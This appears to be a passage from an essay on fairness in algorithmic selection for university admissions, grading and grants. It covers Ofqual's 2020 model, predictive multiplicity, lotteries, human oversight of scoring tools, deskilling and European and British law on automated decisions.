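Ofqual made an exception for small groups because a handful of past results is a poor guide. Where a school had fewer than 15 pupils in a subject, counting earlier years, teachers' grades, which were generous, carried more weight. Small groups accounted for about 8% of A-level entries at fee-charging independent schools but less than 1% at state sixth-form colleges. The share of grades at A or above rose by 5.4 percentage points at independent schools and by 0.2 at sixth-form colleges.

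Whether the model was harder on poorer pupils in general is less clear. Carr (2020) reported in *A level results 2020 poorer pupils see greater drop in calculated grades* that poorer pupils' grades fell further than those of better-off pupils. Ofqual's *Annex Q* describes the changes as similar across social groups overall, with larger reductions for richer pupils at A and A* and for poorer pupils at lower grades. Ofqual's later analysis found no systematic bias against disadvantaged pupils.

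On 17 August Ofqual decided that pupils would get their teachers' grade or the model's, whichever was higher. Its chair, Roger Taylor, acknowledged the distress of students who had received results "for exams they never took" (*Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*). The next day the education secretary said the process had produced more unfairness than appeals could reasonably put right (Williamson, 2020, *Gavin Williamson*).

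Returning to teachers' grades did not make results more equal between schools. In 2019, the share of grades at A or above was 21 percentage points higher at independent schools than at sixth-form colleges. The gap was 27 points under the model and 29 after the government returned to teachers' grades. Independent schools have more pupils close to an A, so more generous grading everywhere would help them more at that grade. Human judgement helped many individual pupils but did not make their grades more comparable. Binns identifies this as a general tension between individual justice and consistency.

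Using group statistics may be a particular problem for something like a grade. Huq accepts them for predictions but is more doubtful when an official has to establish what a person has done, and borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. Suppose a laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend walks past and sees that it is blue. If the screen was in fact another colour, the owner was unlucky, but something must have gone wrong with the friend's eyesight, because the friend's belief responds to the screen itself.

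Ofqual was predicting results in exams that nobody had sat, but pupils and universities treat a grade as a record of what somebody has achieved. A school's past results may be a reasonable guide to how many of its pupils will fail, but they are a poor basis for telling a particular pupil that she has failed.

Ofqual had tested the model on 2019 results, and in 51 of 55 A-level subjects the model put more than 90% of pupils within one grade of their real result. But a pupil can lose a university place over one grade. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) criticises the British exam regulators for doing little human checking of individual results before release and for relying on appeals to catch problems. The right to be an exception would have required them to check individual results first, at least where the model's grades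 and the teachers' were far apart.

### Being given reasons

The philosopher Carissa Véliz told a conference in Oxford that people have to justify their decisions, whereas with algorithms "reasons are missing". Times Higher Education's *Ethicist warns universities against using AI in admissions* (2019) also reports her worry about self-fulfilling predictions. Suppose a system finds that researchers with PhDs from certain universities have done well, and recommends them for grants. The grants will then help them do better, and nobody will find out what the other applicants could have achieved.

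A committee that favours the same universities has the same effect. Véliz's worry is therefore a reason to be careful about any prediction used to decide who gets an opportunity, whether a person or an algorithm makes it. She suggests testing AI systems in randomised trials, as we test new drugs, to see how they change the distribution of opportunities, and a college could test its committee the same way.

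Committees rarely give applicants reasons either. A selective college typically sends a standard rejection letter. Huq notes that many important official decisions come without an explanation, including the US Supreme Court's refusals to hear cases. He adds that an algorithm does have reasons behind it, because people chose its data and purpose, though long before it reached a particular case.

This reply is only partly convincing. The designers' reasons explain why the college has the rule, but Ben wants to know why the rule excluded him. And even if a committee tells him nothing, its members usually had reasons that somebody could ask for, as the courts did with Harvard.

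With a simple formula, a college can give Ben a better answer than most committees could. Under the formula that weights grades at 0.6 and test scores at 0.4, he scores 0.885. If the last successful applicant scored 0.900, the college can tell him that a grade average of 3.7, instead of 3.6, would have matched that score. An officer who says that Ana's application was stronger overall gives him less to check or act on. But the calculation doesn't show why grades should count for 0.6 or why his year as a carer counts for nothing, so the college still has to defend those choices.

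If the rating model is complicated, a second program can estimate which facts mattered most. A language model can write Ben a courteous explanation, but one that doesn't reflect how the rating model assessed him could be worse than none, because he might spend a year correcting a weakness that made no difference.

Reasons are especially useful to an applicant when a decision rests on wrong facts. Huq describes the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was found only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq argues that every system makes some mistakes, even criminal trials, so we should ask whether the system was flawed, not whether it was wrong about Taylor. He expects that letting people review individual decisions would usually add more errors than it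 removed.

The research on formulas gives Huq some support, since people who adjusted a formula's predictions tended to make them worse. But correcting a fact is different from overruling a prediction. If the college's records show that Ben chose easy courses, when his school offered no others, the college can correct the entry and run the same formula again. A college could promise every applicant this kind of correction without letting anyone change a score on a hunch.

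### Being judged by another person

Ben might accept the score and the explanation and still want a human to have made the decision. The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson defend this wish in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They look for a reason that does not depend on accuracy, because they expect people's ability to catch machines' mistakes to become a weaker argument as machines improve. They argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to judgement themselves. Their main example is the jury. A juror can think that she might one day be the defendant, but a computer can't become one.

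Unlike a juror, who could one day stand trial, an admissions officer will never again be a seventeen-year-old applicant, though she probably was one once and her children may be. But selectors can imagine themselves in some applicants' places much more easily than in others'. Many of the South Korean professors could easily imagine themselves as pupils from exam schools, and this made them less fair to everyone else.

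Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that their argument is about equality between citizens, not sympathy. But then an algorithm might meet part of what the argument requires. The ministers and professors who maintain Ireland's points system know that their own children will have to go through it, so the rule they impose can affect them too, even though it can't affect the computer that applies it.

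Huq examines several arguments for a right to a human decision, mainly in dealings with the state, and finds that none supports a general right. He doubts that people always show more respect than machines do. An overworked official is a powerful stranger who may air a person's failings, rank that person in a few minutes, and perhaps take a dislike to them. Ben might prefer not to have a committee discuss his parent's illness. A human might show mercy, but Huq points out that nobody has a right to it. He also suspects that we may want human decisions partly because we are used to them, and that our children may find machine decisions ordinary.

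These are good reasons not to assume that a human decision is more dignified. They don't show that the wish is unimportant to someone who has it. An applicant who tells a college about the worst year of his life may reasonably hope that a person will read about it. The college could meet that hope by having someone read his essay, even if a formula made the choice. But it would be dishonest to let him think the reader could change the result.

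Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human decision. Statisticians call a model calibrated if things happen as often as it predicts, so that about 80% of the students to whom it gives an 80% chance of graduating do graduate. Calibration alone would not be enough for Ben. If 60% of students from his school graduate, a model that gives each of them a 60% chance is perfectly calibrated, even though it ignores everything about them except their school. The right would also have to require the model to use the relevant facts about each person.

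### Which procedure do students think fairer?

*Implications of AI (Un-)Fairness in Higher Education Admissions* surveyed 304 students at a large German university. On average they rated decisions by algorithms as fairer than decisions by people, both in how the decision is made and in who gets what. Students who thought the algorithmic procedure fair were less inclined to protest against it or to leave the university.

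These students already had places, and they were assessing algorithms in general, not one that had just rejected them. Pupils in the United Kingdom found out how a particular model had affected their own prospects in 2020, when all four nations used statistical models for grades. The models differed, but the Office for Statistics Regulation found that none won public confidence. It thinks a widespread belief that the models disadvantaged poorer pupils was a key cause, even though the regulators' own checks had found that gaps between groups did not widen.

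People may also reject an algorithm that works well. Huq describes how Flint, Michigan, under pressure from residents, stopped using a very effective system for finding dangerous water pipes and went back to human decisions, which found far fewer. A college would be wise to ask applicants, including some it turned down, what they think of its procedure. It could learn from their answers whether people will accept the procedure, but not whether the procedure is fair, because people's feelings about a procedure don't always match its fairness.

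### Not being refused arbitrarily

Suppose a college has two models, and each correctly predicts the outcomes of 90 of its last 100 applicants. If the models are wrong about different people, they disagree about 20 of the 100. Equally accurate models can give the same person different scores, which is called predictive multiplicity. The college has to use one of the models, and accuracy gives it no reason to prefer either. An applicant among those 20 may therefore lose a place because of an arbitrary choice between models.

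Small changes in how developers build a model can produce such differences. In the simulation by Lee, Harvey and colleagues, many applicants moved into or out of the top fifth depending on which past applications were in the training sample.

Human selection is arbitrary too, since Ben's chances may depend on which officer reads his file. Kathleen Creel, a philosopher, and Deborah Hellman, a legal scholar, argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that a decision does not wrong someone merely because it is arbitrary. An employer that rejects people over their handwriting may be foolish, but those people can apply elsewhere. Creel and Hellman think arbitrariness becomes a serious moral problem when the same system operates so widely that it shuts the same people out of a whole range of opportunities.

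The arithmetic shows why. Suppose a qualified applicant applies to ten colleges, and each wrongly refuses such applicants half the time. If the colleges judge independently, the chance that all ten refuse is

0.5¹⁰ = 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%

If all ten selectors use the same system, and it gives the same answer each time, the chance that all ten wrongly refuse an applicant is 50%. Applicants get an average of five wrong refusals out of ten whether the selectors share a system or decide independently. But almost every applicant gets at least one offer when the selectors decide independently, while under a shared system half get ten offers, of which they can accept only one, and the other half get none.

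Greater accuracy does not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose the shared system wrongly refuses only 20% of qualified applicants. It makes far fewer mistakes than the ten independent colleges, yet it leaves 20% of these applicants without a place, compared with 0.1% when the colleges decide independently. Cen and Raghavan similarly argue that a popular hiring algorithm that underestimates someone may keep that person out of one job after another, whereas human employers make more varied mistakes, so one may like a CV that another rejected.

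Real selectors are not fully independent. If ten colleges shared a view of one applicant in five and judged the others independently, all ten would refuse about 10% of these applicants, not 0.1%. Harvard, Yale and Princeton all used "character" to admit fewer Jewish students, so an applicant whom one of them refused for being Jewish could not count on the others. A national exam is also a shared system, because one bad day counts against a pupil everywhere that uses the result.

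Buying algorithms from different companies would not make colleges' decisions independent either. The three language models that marked British psychology assignments tended to err in the same direction, although each came from a different company. Colleges could do more to preserve variety by choosing different aims. If one rewards high grades and another rewards progress in difficult circumstances, Ben has two real chances.

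Sharing a system can also hurt the institutions. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan model firms that choose from the same pool of candidates. They prove mathematically that each firm can have good reason to adopt a shared algorithm that is more accurate than its own staff, even though the firms together would have hired better people by relying on their staff. When two firms share a ranking, the one that chooses second has to take the second name on the list. If it uses its own ranking, it usually gets its first choice, since the other firm may well have preferred someone else.

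### Would a lottery be fairer?

If much of the choice between qualified applicants is arbitrary, a college could acknowledge this and draw lots among those who meet a minimum standard, as Wang and colleagues suggest. A lottery would give everyone who met the standard the same chance, and coaching could not improve those odds. Losing would not be a judgment of an applicant's worth, so it may be easier to bear than a committee's considered rejection.

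A lottery is arbitrary in a different way from a model, because it gives Ben a real chance each time he applies and everybody knows the result is luck. If a model happens to misjudge him, he has no real chance, and he may have none next year or at any other college that uses the same model. The college may also tell him, and believe, that the result reflects his merit.

Separate lotteries would change who gets a place but not how many places there are, so they would protect applicants from being shut out everywhere only if the odds were reasonable. If applicants each entered ten lotteries with a 50% chance in each, about one in 1,000 would get no offer. At very selective colleges the chance might be 5%, and about 60% (0.95¹⁰) would get no offer from ten lotteries.

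The lottery also makes no use of what the college knows about applicants above the line. By an estimate based on Kuncel and colleagues' results, a formula can correctly predict which of two students will get better grades about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Ana could fairly object that her extra work had earned her nothing. The college could partly meet her objection by giving stronger applicants more tickets. If Ana had three tickets and Ben had two, she would have a 60% chance of winning a single place between them, and he would have a 40% chance. But the college would then have to justify the number of tickets, much as it has to justify the weights in a formula.

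Someone also has to set the minimum standard. If the minimum average were 3.7, Ben would never enter the draw, and he would have the same complaint about the cutoff that he had about the formula. A lottery does not judge anyone as an individual. It works best when the college has already looked at the applicants carefully and has no good reason left to choose one over another.

This suggests using a lottery only for close cases, which predictive multiplicity could help to identify. The college would train many equally good models, admit the applicants whom nearly all of them select, and draw lots among those whom only some select. In the simulation by Lee, Harvey and colleagues, with data on race included, about 9% of applicants were almost always in the top fifth and 31% were sometimes in it. If there had been places for a fifth of applicants, the second group would have competed for enough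 places to admit roughly 11% of all applicants, giving each of them about a one-in-three chance. But the models could all wrongly reject Ben, because none of them had any information about his parent's illness. He would then get into the draw only if somebody read the counsellor's letter first.

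## Does keeping a human in charge preserve human judgement?

Institutions that bring algorithms into selection usually promise that people will still make the decisions. This seems to combine a formula's consistency with a person's ability to notice details such as a counsellor's letter. But the promise does little to preserve human judgement unless the person deciding has information besides the algorithm's output and is free to disagree with it. Someone can have the final say over a list of applicants without opening most of the files, or can open a file and simply follow the score beside it.

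### A machine as second reader

Virginia Tech, a public university in the United States, received a record 57,622 first-year applications for autumn 2025. Applicants write four short essays. Two members of staff used to score each essay on a 12-point scale, and a third stepped in if the scores differed by more than four points. For the following admissions round, the university replaced one of the two scorers with a language model. A second person now reads an essay only if the two scores differ by more than two points. The university's researchers trained the model on past applicants' essays and the scoring guide, according to Fortune (2025).

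Virginia Tech's *FAQs* describe the model's role as to "confirm, not replace" the human score, and admissions staff still make every decision. Using the model could greatly reduce the amount staff read. At four per applicant, there are about 230,000 essays, which required at least 460,000 human readings under the old system. If the person and the model differed by more than two points on a fifth of the essays, staff would now do about 277,000 readings.

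A second person used to read every essay, but now does so only when the model's score is far enough from the first reader's, so the lower threshold does not necessarily make the new system stricter. Suppose a reader gives Ben's essay a 6 because the prose is plain, and the model gives it a 7 because it learnt from readers with the same taste. No second person will read the essay, though some would not have shared that taste. A model trained on an office's past scores should be good at catching a reader who was tired or unusually harsh, but poor at catching one whose prejudices are common in the office.

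It also matters whether readers see the model's score before giving their own. Harvard's Department of Government hid earlier scores from its second readers because they found it so hard not to be swayed by them. Even readers who never see the model's score may learn which of their own scores tend to bring in a colleague, and start to avoid giving them. The university says it will keep evaluating the system. It would be especially useful to know how often a colleague is called in, and whether that colleague usually agrees with the first reader or the model.

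Juan Espinoza, who runs enrolment at Virginia Tech, told Fortune that several other colleges were interested but wary of a backlash. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill had already drawn criticism after its student newspaper reported that it was using AI to assess applicants' writing. The university, too, says that trained people evaluate every application.

### Half the proposals rejected unread

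A promise of human control can guarantee little, as a small British research competition in 2026 shows. CRANE, a cybersecurity research network that receives public money through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), offered about £580,000 in total, contributing up to £50,000 to each project. In its call for proposals, CRANE (2026) told applicants that it might use AI tools "in initial assessment", that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews, and that an award panel would decide the final ranking. Its suggested research topics included how to avoid automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily.

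AI then rejected half the proposals before any person had seen them, as Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported in September. The panel may well have ranked every proposal that reached it. If so, CRANE kept its promise about final rankings, but that promise didn't help the applicants AI had already rejected. After a backlash from academics, the network agreed to review all the applications again, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026).

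UKRI announced changes to its grant assessment two weeks before the first of these reports. Its chief executive, Ian Chapman, promised to keep "expert human judgement at the heart of every decision". UKRI planned to start with a retrospective trial, comparing AI's conclusions about past applications with the decisions people made. This puts no applicant at risk, but it can only show whether AI agrees with past panels, which can make mistakes themselves.

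In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Yusuf (2026) tested six openly available models on 2,267 applications to two British research councils. Scores from the best model, Gemma 3 27B, had a rank correlation of .26 with the reviewers' average scores, even when each model score was an average of ten attempts. If the scores follow a bell curve, we estimate that using this model to reject the bottom half of proposals would throw out about 31% of those that reviewers would have put in their top tenth. Rejecting only the bottom tenth would throw out about 3.5% of them.

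CRANE may have used a better model, since these six are small or old by the standards of 2026. Human reviewers are not very reliable either. The model's scores correlated at .19 with those of individual reviewers, on average, while the reviewers' scores correlated with each other at only .24. A single human reviewer who could reject half the proposals would therefore also have lost many good ones. Funding panel members' scores correlated more with one another (.38) and less with the model's (.14). Yusuf concludes that such models are too weak to replace experts at the panel stage, but might help pick out the weakest proposals or replace one reviewer.

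The "la Caixa" Foundation, a Spanish funder of biomedical research, has people check the proposals that its AI model flags as unlikely to succeed. In 2025 the model flagged 122 of 714 proposals, and two human reviewers rescued 46 of them, according to Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*. The foundation rejected the other 76 and sent the remaining 638 proposals, including the 46 rescued ones, to specialists. The reviewers overruled the model in 38% of the flagged cases, so they were not just approving its choices, but we would need to know how the rescued proposals did later to say whether the reviewers were right.

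People at "la Caixa" check the model's rejections, which would otherwise be final. If the model passes a weak proposal, a specialist spends some time on it but can still turn it down. A college with too few readers could use the same design, but its staff would have to read the files the model marks for rejection, and an office short of time will be tempted to skip those and read the rest instead.

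### Two scores for the same applicant

The best evidence on whether a score sways admissions officers comes from an experiment that Lee and colleagues ran in the 2022 admissions round, at the university whose officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. The ideal test would show some officers a higher score and others a lower one for the same applicant, but it would be unethical to give an applicant a score known to be too low.

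Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by using predictive multiplicity. They built two models by the same method, one trained on the previous year's decisions and the other on those of the previous two years. Neither used scores from the main admissions tests. The models were about equally accurate on unseen cases, yet they gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants. Where the scores differed, the gap averaged about two points. Differences were most common among applicants in the middle of the range.

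For each applicant, the researchers chose at random which of the two scores to display, and the officers did not know which model had produced it. Suppose one model gave Ben a 4 and the other a 6. If the scores swayed officers, applicants like him would get in more often when the officer saw the 6. The table covers the 14,305 applicants the models scored differently.

| Which model scored the applicant higher | Applicants | Admitted when officers saw the lower score | Admitted when officers saw the higher score | Difference, in percentage points |
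|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year model | 7,166 | 4.2% | 4.5% | 0.29 |
| Two-year model | 7,139 | 3.7% | 4.3% | 0.56 |
| Either | 14,305 | 4.0% | 4.4% | 0.42 |

The overall difference of 0.42 points has a standard error of 0.33, so it could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues found little evidence that the choice of score affected decisions. They add that the data rule out an effect larger than about one point, but not a smaller one.

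However, one point is a lot when so few people get in. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 points. If the true effect were at the top of that range, showing the officer the higher score would raise an applicant's chance of getting in from 4% to about 5%, an increase of more than a quarter, and roughly 150 of these decisions would depend on which model's score the officer saw. If the effect were near zero, hardly any would. Although the experiment is large, its results are consistent with both possibilities.

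Some further checks support the researchers' reading. If officers were following the scores, a gap of five points should matter more than a gap of one, but the results for larger gaps are inconsistent. When the one-year model's score was three points higher, displaying it lowered the admission rate by 3.7 points. When the two-year model's score was four points higher, displaying it raised the rate by 3.7 points. These opposite effects look like chance. The researchers also found no consistent effect among the 3,561 applicants who received a 9 or 10 from at least one model, a group with a much better chance of admission.

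Suppose the score had no effect. Officers may have ignored it, or they may have used it while allowing for its imprecision, since a 4 might as easily have been a 6. Lee and colleagues accept that they cannot tell which. If officers ignored the score, their judgement survived because the tool did nothing. Applicants with higher scores got in more often, but the models were built to predict officers' decisions, so the same pattern would appear even if no officer had looked at the score. The pattern therefore doesn't support the researchers' view that the scores were a meaningful input.

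The experiment also had no control group, since officers saw a score for every applicant. The two models' scores correlated at .75. If both gave Ben a 3 because his record resembled those of past rejected applicants, either score could have discouraged the officer, and comparing the two would not reveal it. The scores may also have changed which files officers opened first. A college could measure these effects by hiding the score for a random share of its applicants. Researchers ran a similar test in an American court, giving judges a risk assessment for only some defendants awaiting trial. Lee and colleagues report that the assessments had little overall effect on the judges' decisions.

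Admissions officers elsewhere might respond differently, for example if they were new, had hundreds of files to finish and saw "recommended: reject" on the screen. The officers in this experiment were experienced, and their managers presented the score as a rough guide to where attention was needed. No cutoff depended on the score, and the university expected officers to use their own discretion.

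### Relying too much and too little

A person working with an algorithm can go wrong by following it when it is mistaken (over-reliance) or by rejecting its advice when it is right (under-reliance). Psychologists have found both. In some experiments, people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it err, even though it was still doing better than the available human. In others, they gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person.

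Avoiding both errors is hard. By the earlier estimates, a formula correctly picks which of two students will get better grades 70% of the time, and a person does so 66% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree about 44% of pairs, and the formula will be right in 55% of those disagreements. If an officer could somehow tell which of them was right whenever they disagreed, she would choose correctly for 90% of pairs.

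The 90% is why people have high hopes for combining humans and machines. But to do better than the formula alone, the officer has to pick the right side in more than 55% of disagreements, and a vague sense that the formula is missing something may not be enough. The possible gain is also smaller in practice, because people and formulas tend to be wrong about some of the same students.

The evidence on whether people can tell when to intervene is mixed. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. They also cite a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which staff at an American child-welfare hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

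The hotline staff could probably notice a wrong score because they knew things about the family from other sources. An officer who has read the counsellor's letter can likewise see that the model has treated Ben's bad year as an ordinary one. An officer who has only the score and the grades used to calculate it can do little more than repeat the calculation less consistently.

### What advisers knew at Georgia State

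Georgia State University has unusually detailed records of people using knowledge that an algorithm lacked. From 2016 it took part in a randomised trial of intensive advising, in which software flagged students at academic risk and specially trained advisers decided how to help. About half of its 1,037 students in the trial got the intensive advising. After four years their grade average was 0.16 points higher than the other students', and after six years their graduation rate was 7% higher. Georgia State was the only one of eleven participating institutions with a significant benefit.

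*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examined how much the advisers' own judgement had contributed. Five advisers recorded what they did in each of 5,269 meetings, choosing from a list of 20 actions, such as correcting a student's schedule or sending the student to a careers counsellor. The researchers compared students who looked alike in the data available to an algorithm. If an adviser's choice of action was still related to how these students did later, the adviser might have been responding to something missing from the data.

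Five kinds of action passed this test, and Schechtman and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of the advisers' interventions were plausibly well targeted in this way. Consistent with this, the advisers' notes cover money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances, much of which a student would tell a person but not enter in a form.

The researchers acknowledge that the test cannot prove the advisers had such skill. An action that helped every student equally would also be related to later results, even if advisers had assigned it at random. With 20 actions to test, about one might pass by chance. The researchers also had no record of the software's actual risk predictions, so they could not check when the advisers had departed from them.

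Unlike most admissions officers, advisers meet the student, often many times, and can ask what went wrong. They can also help one student without taking anything away from another. An officer who reads about Ben's sick parent has information the model did not have, but she still has to decide how to weigh it against Ana's record, and the Georgia State study includes no comparable decision.

### Whose cases do people overrule?

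People do not overrule algorithms at random, so their discretion can narrow or widen gaps in outcomes between groups. Lee and colleagues describe an example of each.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer reports of child neglect or abuse see a risk score and decide which reports the county should investigate. Cheng and colleagues found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children. The staff reduced the gap to 9% by judging each report as a whole, much as admissions officers do in holistic review. This shows that the staff were not simply following the algorithm. It does not show that their decisions were better, because a smaller gap could mean that the county investigated some families needlessly or missed children in danger.

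Kentucky gave its judges a recommended default for bail, based on a risk score. According to Albright, judges overrode it to impose harsher conditions more often on Black defendants than on comparable white defendants. Judicial discretion therefore widened the racial gap in who stayed in jail before trial. The judges were exercising independent judgement, but an institution that counted only how often its staff disagreed with an algorithm would not detect this disparity.

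A college that lets officers overrule a formula should likewise record which applicants they overrule it for. The South Korean professors who favoured pupils from exam schools would have used such a power to help those pupils, and they might have had a sensible reason for each exception. The pattern would appear only when somebody looked at a few hundred exceptions together.

Discretion can also move to less visible parts of the work. Brayne and Christin observed an American police department and a criminal court, and found that staff resisted algorithmic tools and that discretion tended to shift in this way where the tools took hold. In admissions, it might move to choosing which schools to visit or which applicants to call about a missing document. A college could then publish a consistent formula for ranking applicants while its staff decided informally whose files were complete enough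 to rank.

The effect of a tool may also change over time. When Virginia's courts introduced risk scores for sentencing, judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores but were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores. They also used the scores less as the years passed. A trial in a tool's first year could therefore be a misleading guide to its effect several years later. Use could also grow if staff come to trust the tool or have to read more files each year.

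### Does judgement fade without practice?

Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman worry, in *AI and Phronesis* (2022), that people may eventually lose their capacity for judgement. They start from Aristotle's view that we acquire practical wisdom, like courage, by practising it. Most of that practice comes from small, everyday choices, which we are happiest to give to machines because they are dull and little seems to depend on any one of them. Without that practice, people may no longer be able to make the difficult choices they meant to keep for themselves.

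Suppose the college lets a formula settle the ordinary cases and sends its officers only the unusual ones, like Eva, who finished school in a refugee camp. This saves the officers time, but they learn to recognise an unusual file by reading many ordinary ones. Without that experience, an officer may not see that a single bad year in a good record calls for an explanation. The officers who eventually replace the system's designers will lack the experience their predecessors had.

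Most of the evidence for this kind of decline comes from other kinds of work. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics introduced AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one growth of a type that can become cancer in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The AI was not assigned at random, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of the fall. Spotting a growth on a screen is also very different from deciding how much a year of caring for a parent should count in a selection decision.

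The argument also assumes that routine practice had made people good at the task. Admissions officers rarely find out whether their forecasts were right, so reading another thousand files may do little to improve their predictions of who will flourish. A college that uses a formula for those predictions may therefore lose little skill. It could lose more of what officers do learn on the job, such as what a given school offers or how to argue with a colleague about what is fair. It will need people with that knowledge whenever it has to decide whether the formula's aims are still right.

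A college could reduce this risk with fairly little effort by having officers read a random 5% of files in full and decide on them without seeing any score. At Virginia Tech's size, that would be about 2,900 applications a year. New officers would get practice, and the college would learn what its formula tends to miss. The college would have to act on what the officers found, or they would soon treat the exercise as a chore.

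### What the law requires

European law distinguishes between decisions that people make with a computer's help and decisions that a computer makes alone. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Guidance from European data protection authorities lists university admissions among the decisions that can be this serious.

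The right has exceptions. An organisation may decide by computer alone if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and includes safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

Whether Article 22 applies depends largely on the word "solely". According to the same guidance, an organisation can't escape Article 22 by having an employee routinely apply a computer's output without really influencing the result. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score to decide whether to give someone a loan. A university whose officers nearly always followed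 a score might face a similar argument.

The EU's AI Act classes AI that determines admission to education, or evaluates what students have learnt, as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them, which includes understanding their limits, staying alert to automation bias and disregarding their output. Universities that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them until December 2027.

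Britain kept the European rule after leaving the EU, then loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can now make significant decisions by computer alone in many more circumstances, although tighter limits remain where a decision relies on sensitive information such as health or ethnicity. They must tell people about such decisions and let them give their views, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement".

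An institution could test whether human involvement is meaningful as Lee and colleagues did, by checking how often changing the score changes the decision. If it nearly always does, the person in charge is a formality. If it seldom does, somebody is deciding on other grounds, which may be bad, as they were in Kentucky. Lee and colleagues also cite Ben Green's warning that governments have repeatedly used requirements for human oversight to justify systems whose underlying problems nobody had fixed.

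A right to human intervention after a refusal also offers less protection than it seems to. To use it, Ben would have to know that a computer had rejected him and suspect that it had missed something. The applicants to CRANE, academics who could complain publicly and together, got a new review within weeks. A seventeen-year-old with a standard rejection letter is less likely to complain.

### Who should do which part?

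Humans and machines can share a selection in several ways, and the one that feels most human may not make the best use of human judgement. Suppose a language model summarises every application in half a page, and an officer decides from the summaries. She makes every decision, but the summaries determine what she knows about each applicant. She is left to combine the information, which people have usually done no better than formulas. If the summary of Ben's file leaves out his parent's illness, she is free to take it into account but won't know about it.

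The reverse arrangement, Dawes's division of labour, makes better use of both people and formulas. People set the aims and weights, and rate the parts of the file that need interpretation. For example, one reader might rate the difficulty of Ben's circumstances 9 out of 10. A formula then combines the information. This may seem cold because no officer decides the case as a whole, but the result depends on human judgement at nearly every step.

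This could also save time. If an officer with 875 files only had to check the facts and rate the applicants' circumstances, and this took ten minutes a file instead of twenty, she would save about 146 hours. The college could use that time to give 73 applicants with unusual cases two hours each, which is long enough to telephone the charity that ran Eva's lessons.

The college first has to find the unusual cases, and it should not depend on a model to do this, because current models have not proved good at detecting cases they can't handle reliably. A simple rule can send any file without a transcript to a person, which would catch Eva's. The form can include a question about whether anything outside school affected the applicant's grades, and counsellors can request a closer look at a file. Some people will exaggerate, and some who should ask for a closer look won't, because they are too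 proud or too badly advised. The random 5% of files that officers read in full would help the college estimate roughly how many people it was missing because they didn't ask.

The college could let officers who review requests for exceptions correct any fact or add one the formula omits, but not change an applicant's total score on a hunch. Officers should record their reasons in terms that another officer could apply to other applicants. If the same reason recurs, the college can add it to the formula the following year.

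A machine could also check people's consistency without taking over any decision. After an officer excused Ben's bad year, a program could show her five applicants with a similar dip whom she had rejected, so that she could consider whether she meant to treat them differently. She might find a good reason in their files or realise that she had been in a better mood that morning. This would use a computer's memory to improve her judgement, but it would take up her time, while the other arrangements save it.

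Whoever hears a request for an exception should also see who would lose out if it were granted. An officer who hears only about Ben's year at home will naturally want to help him. She should have to read Ana's file before she decides, because Ana will lose the place if Ben gets it.
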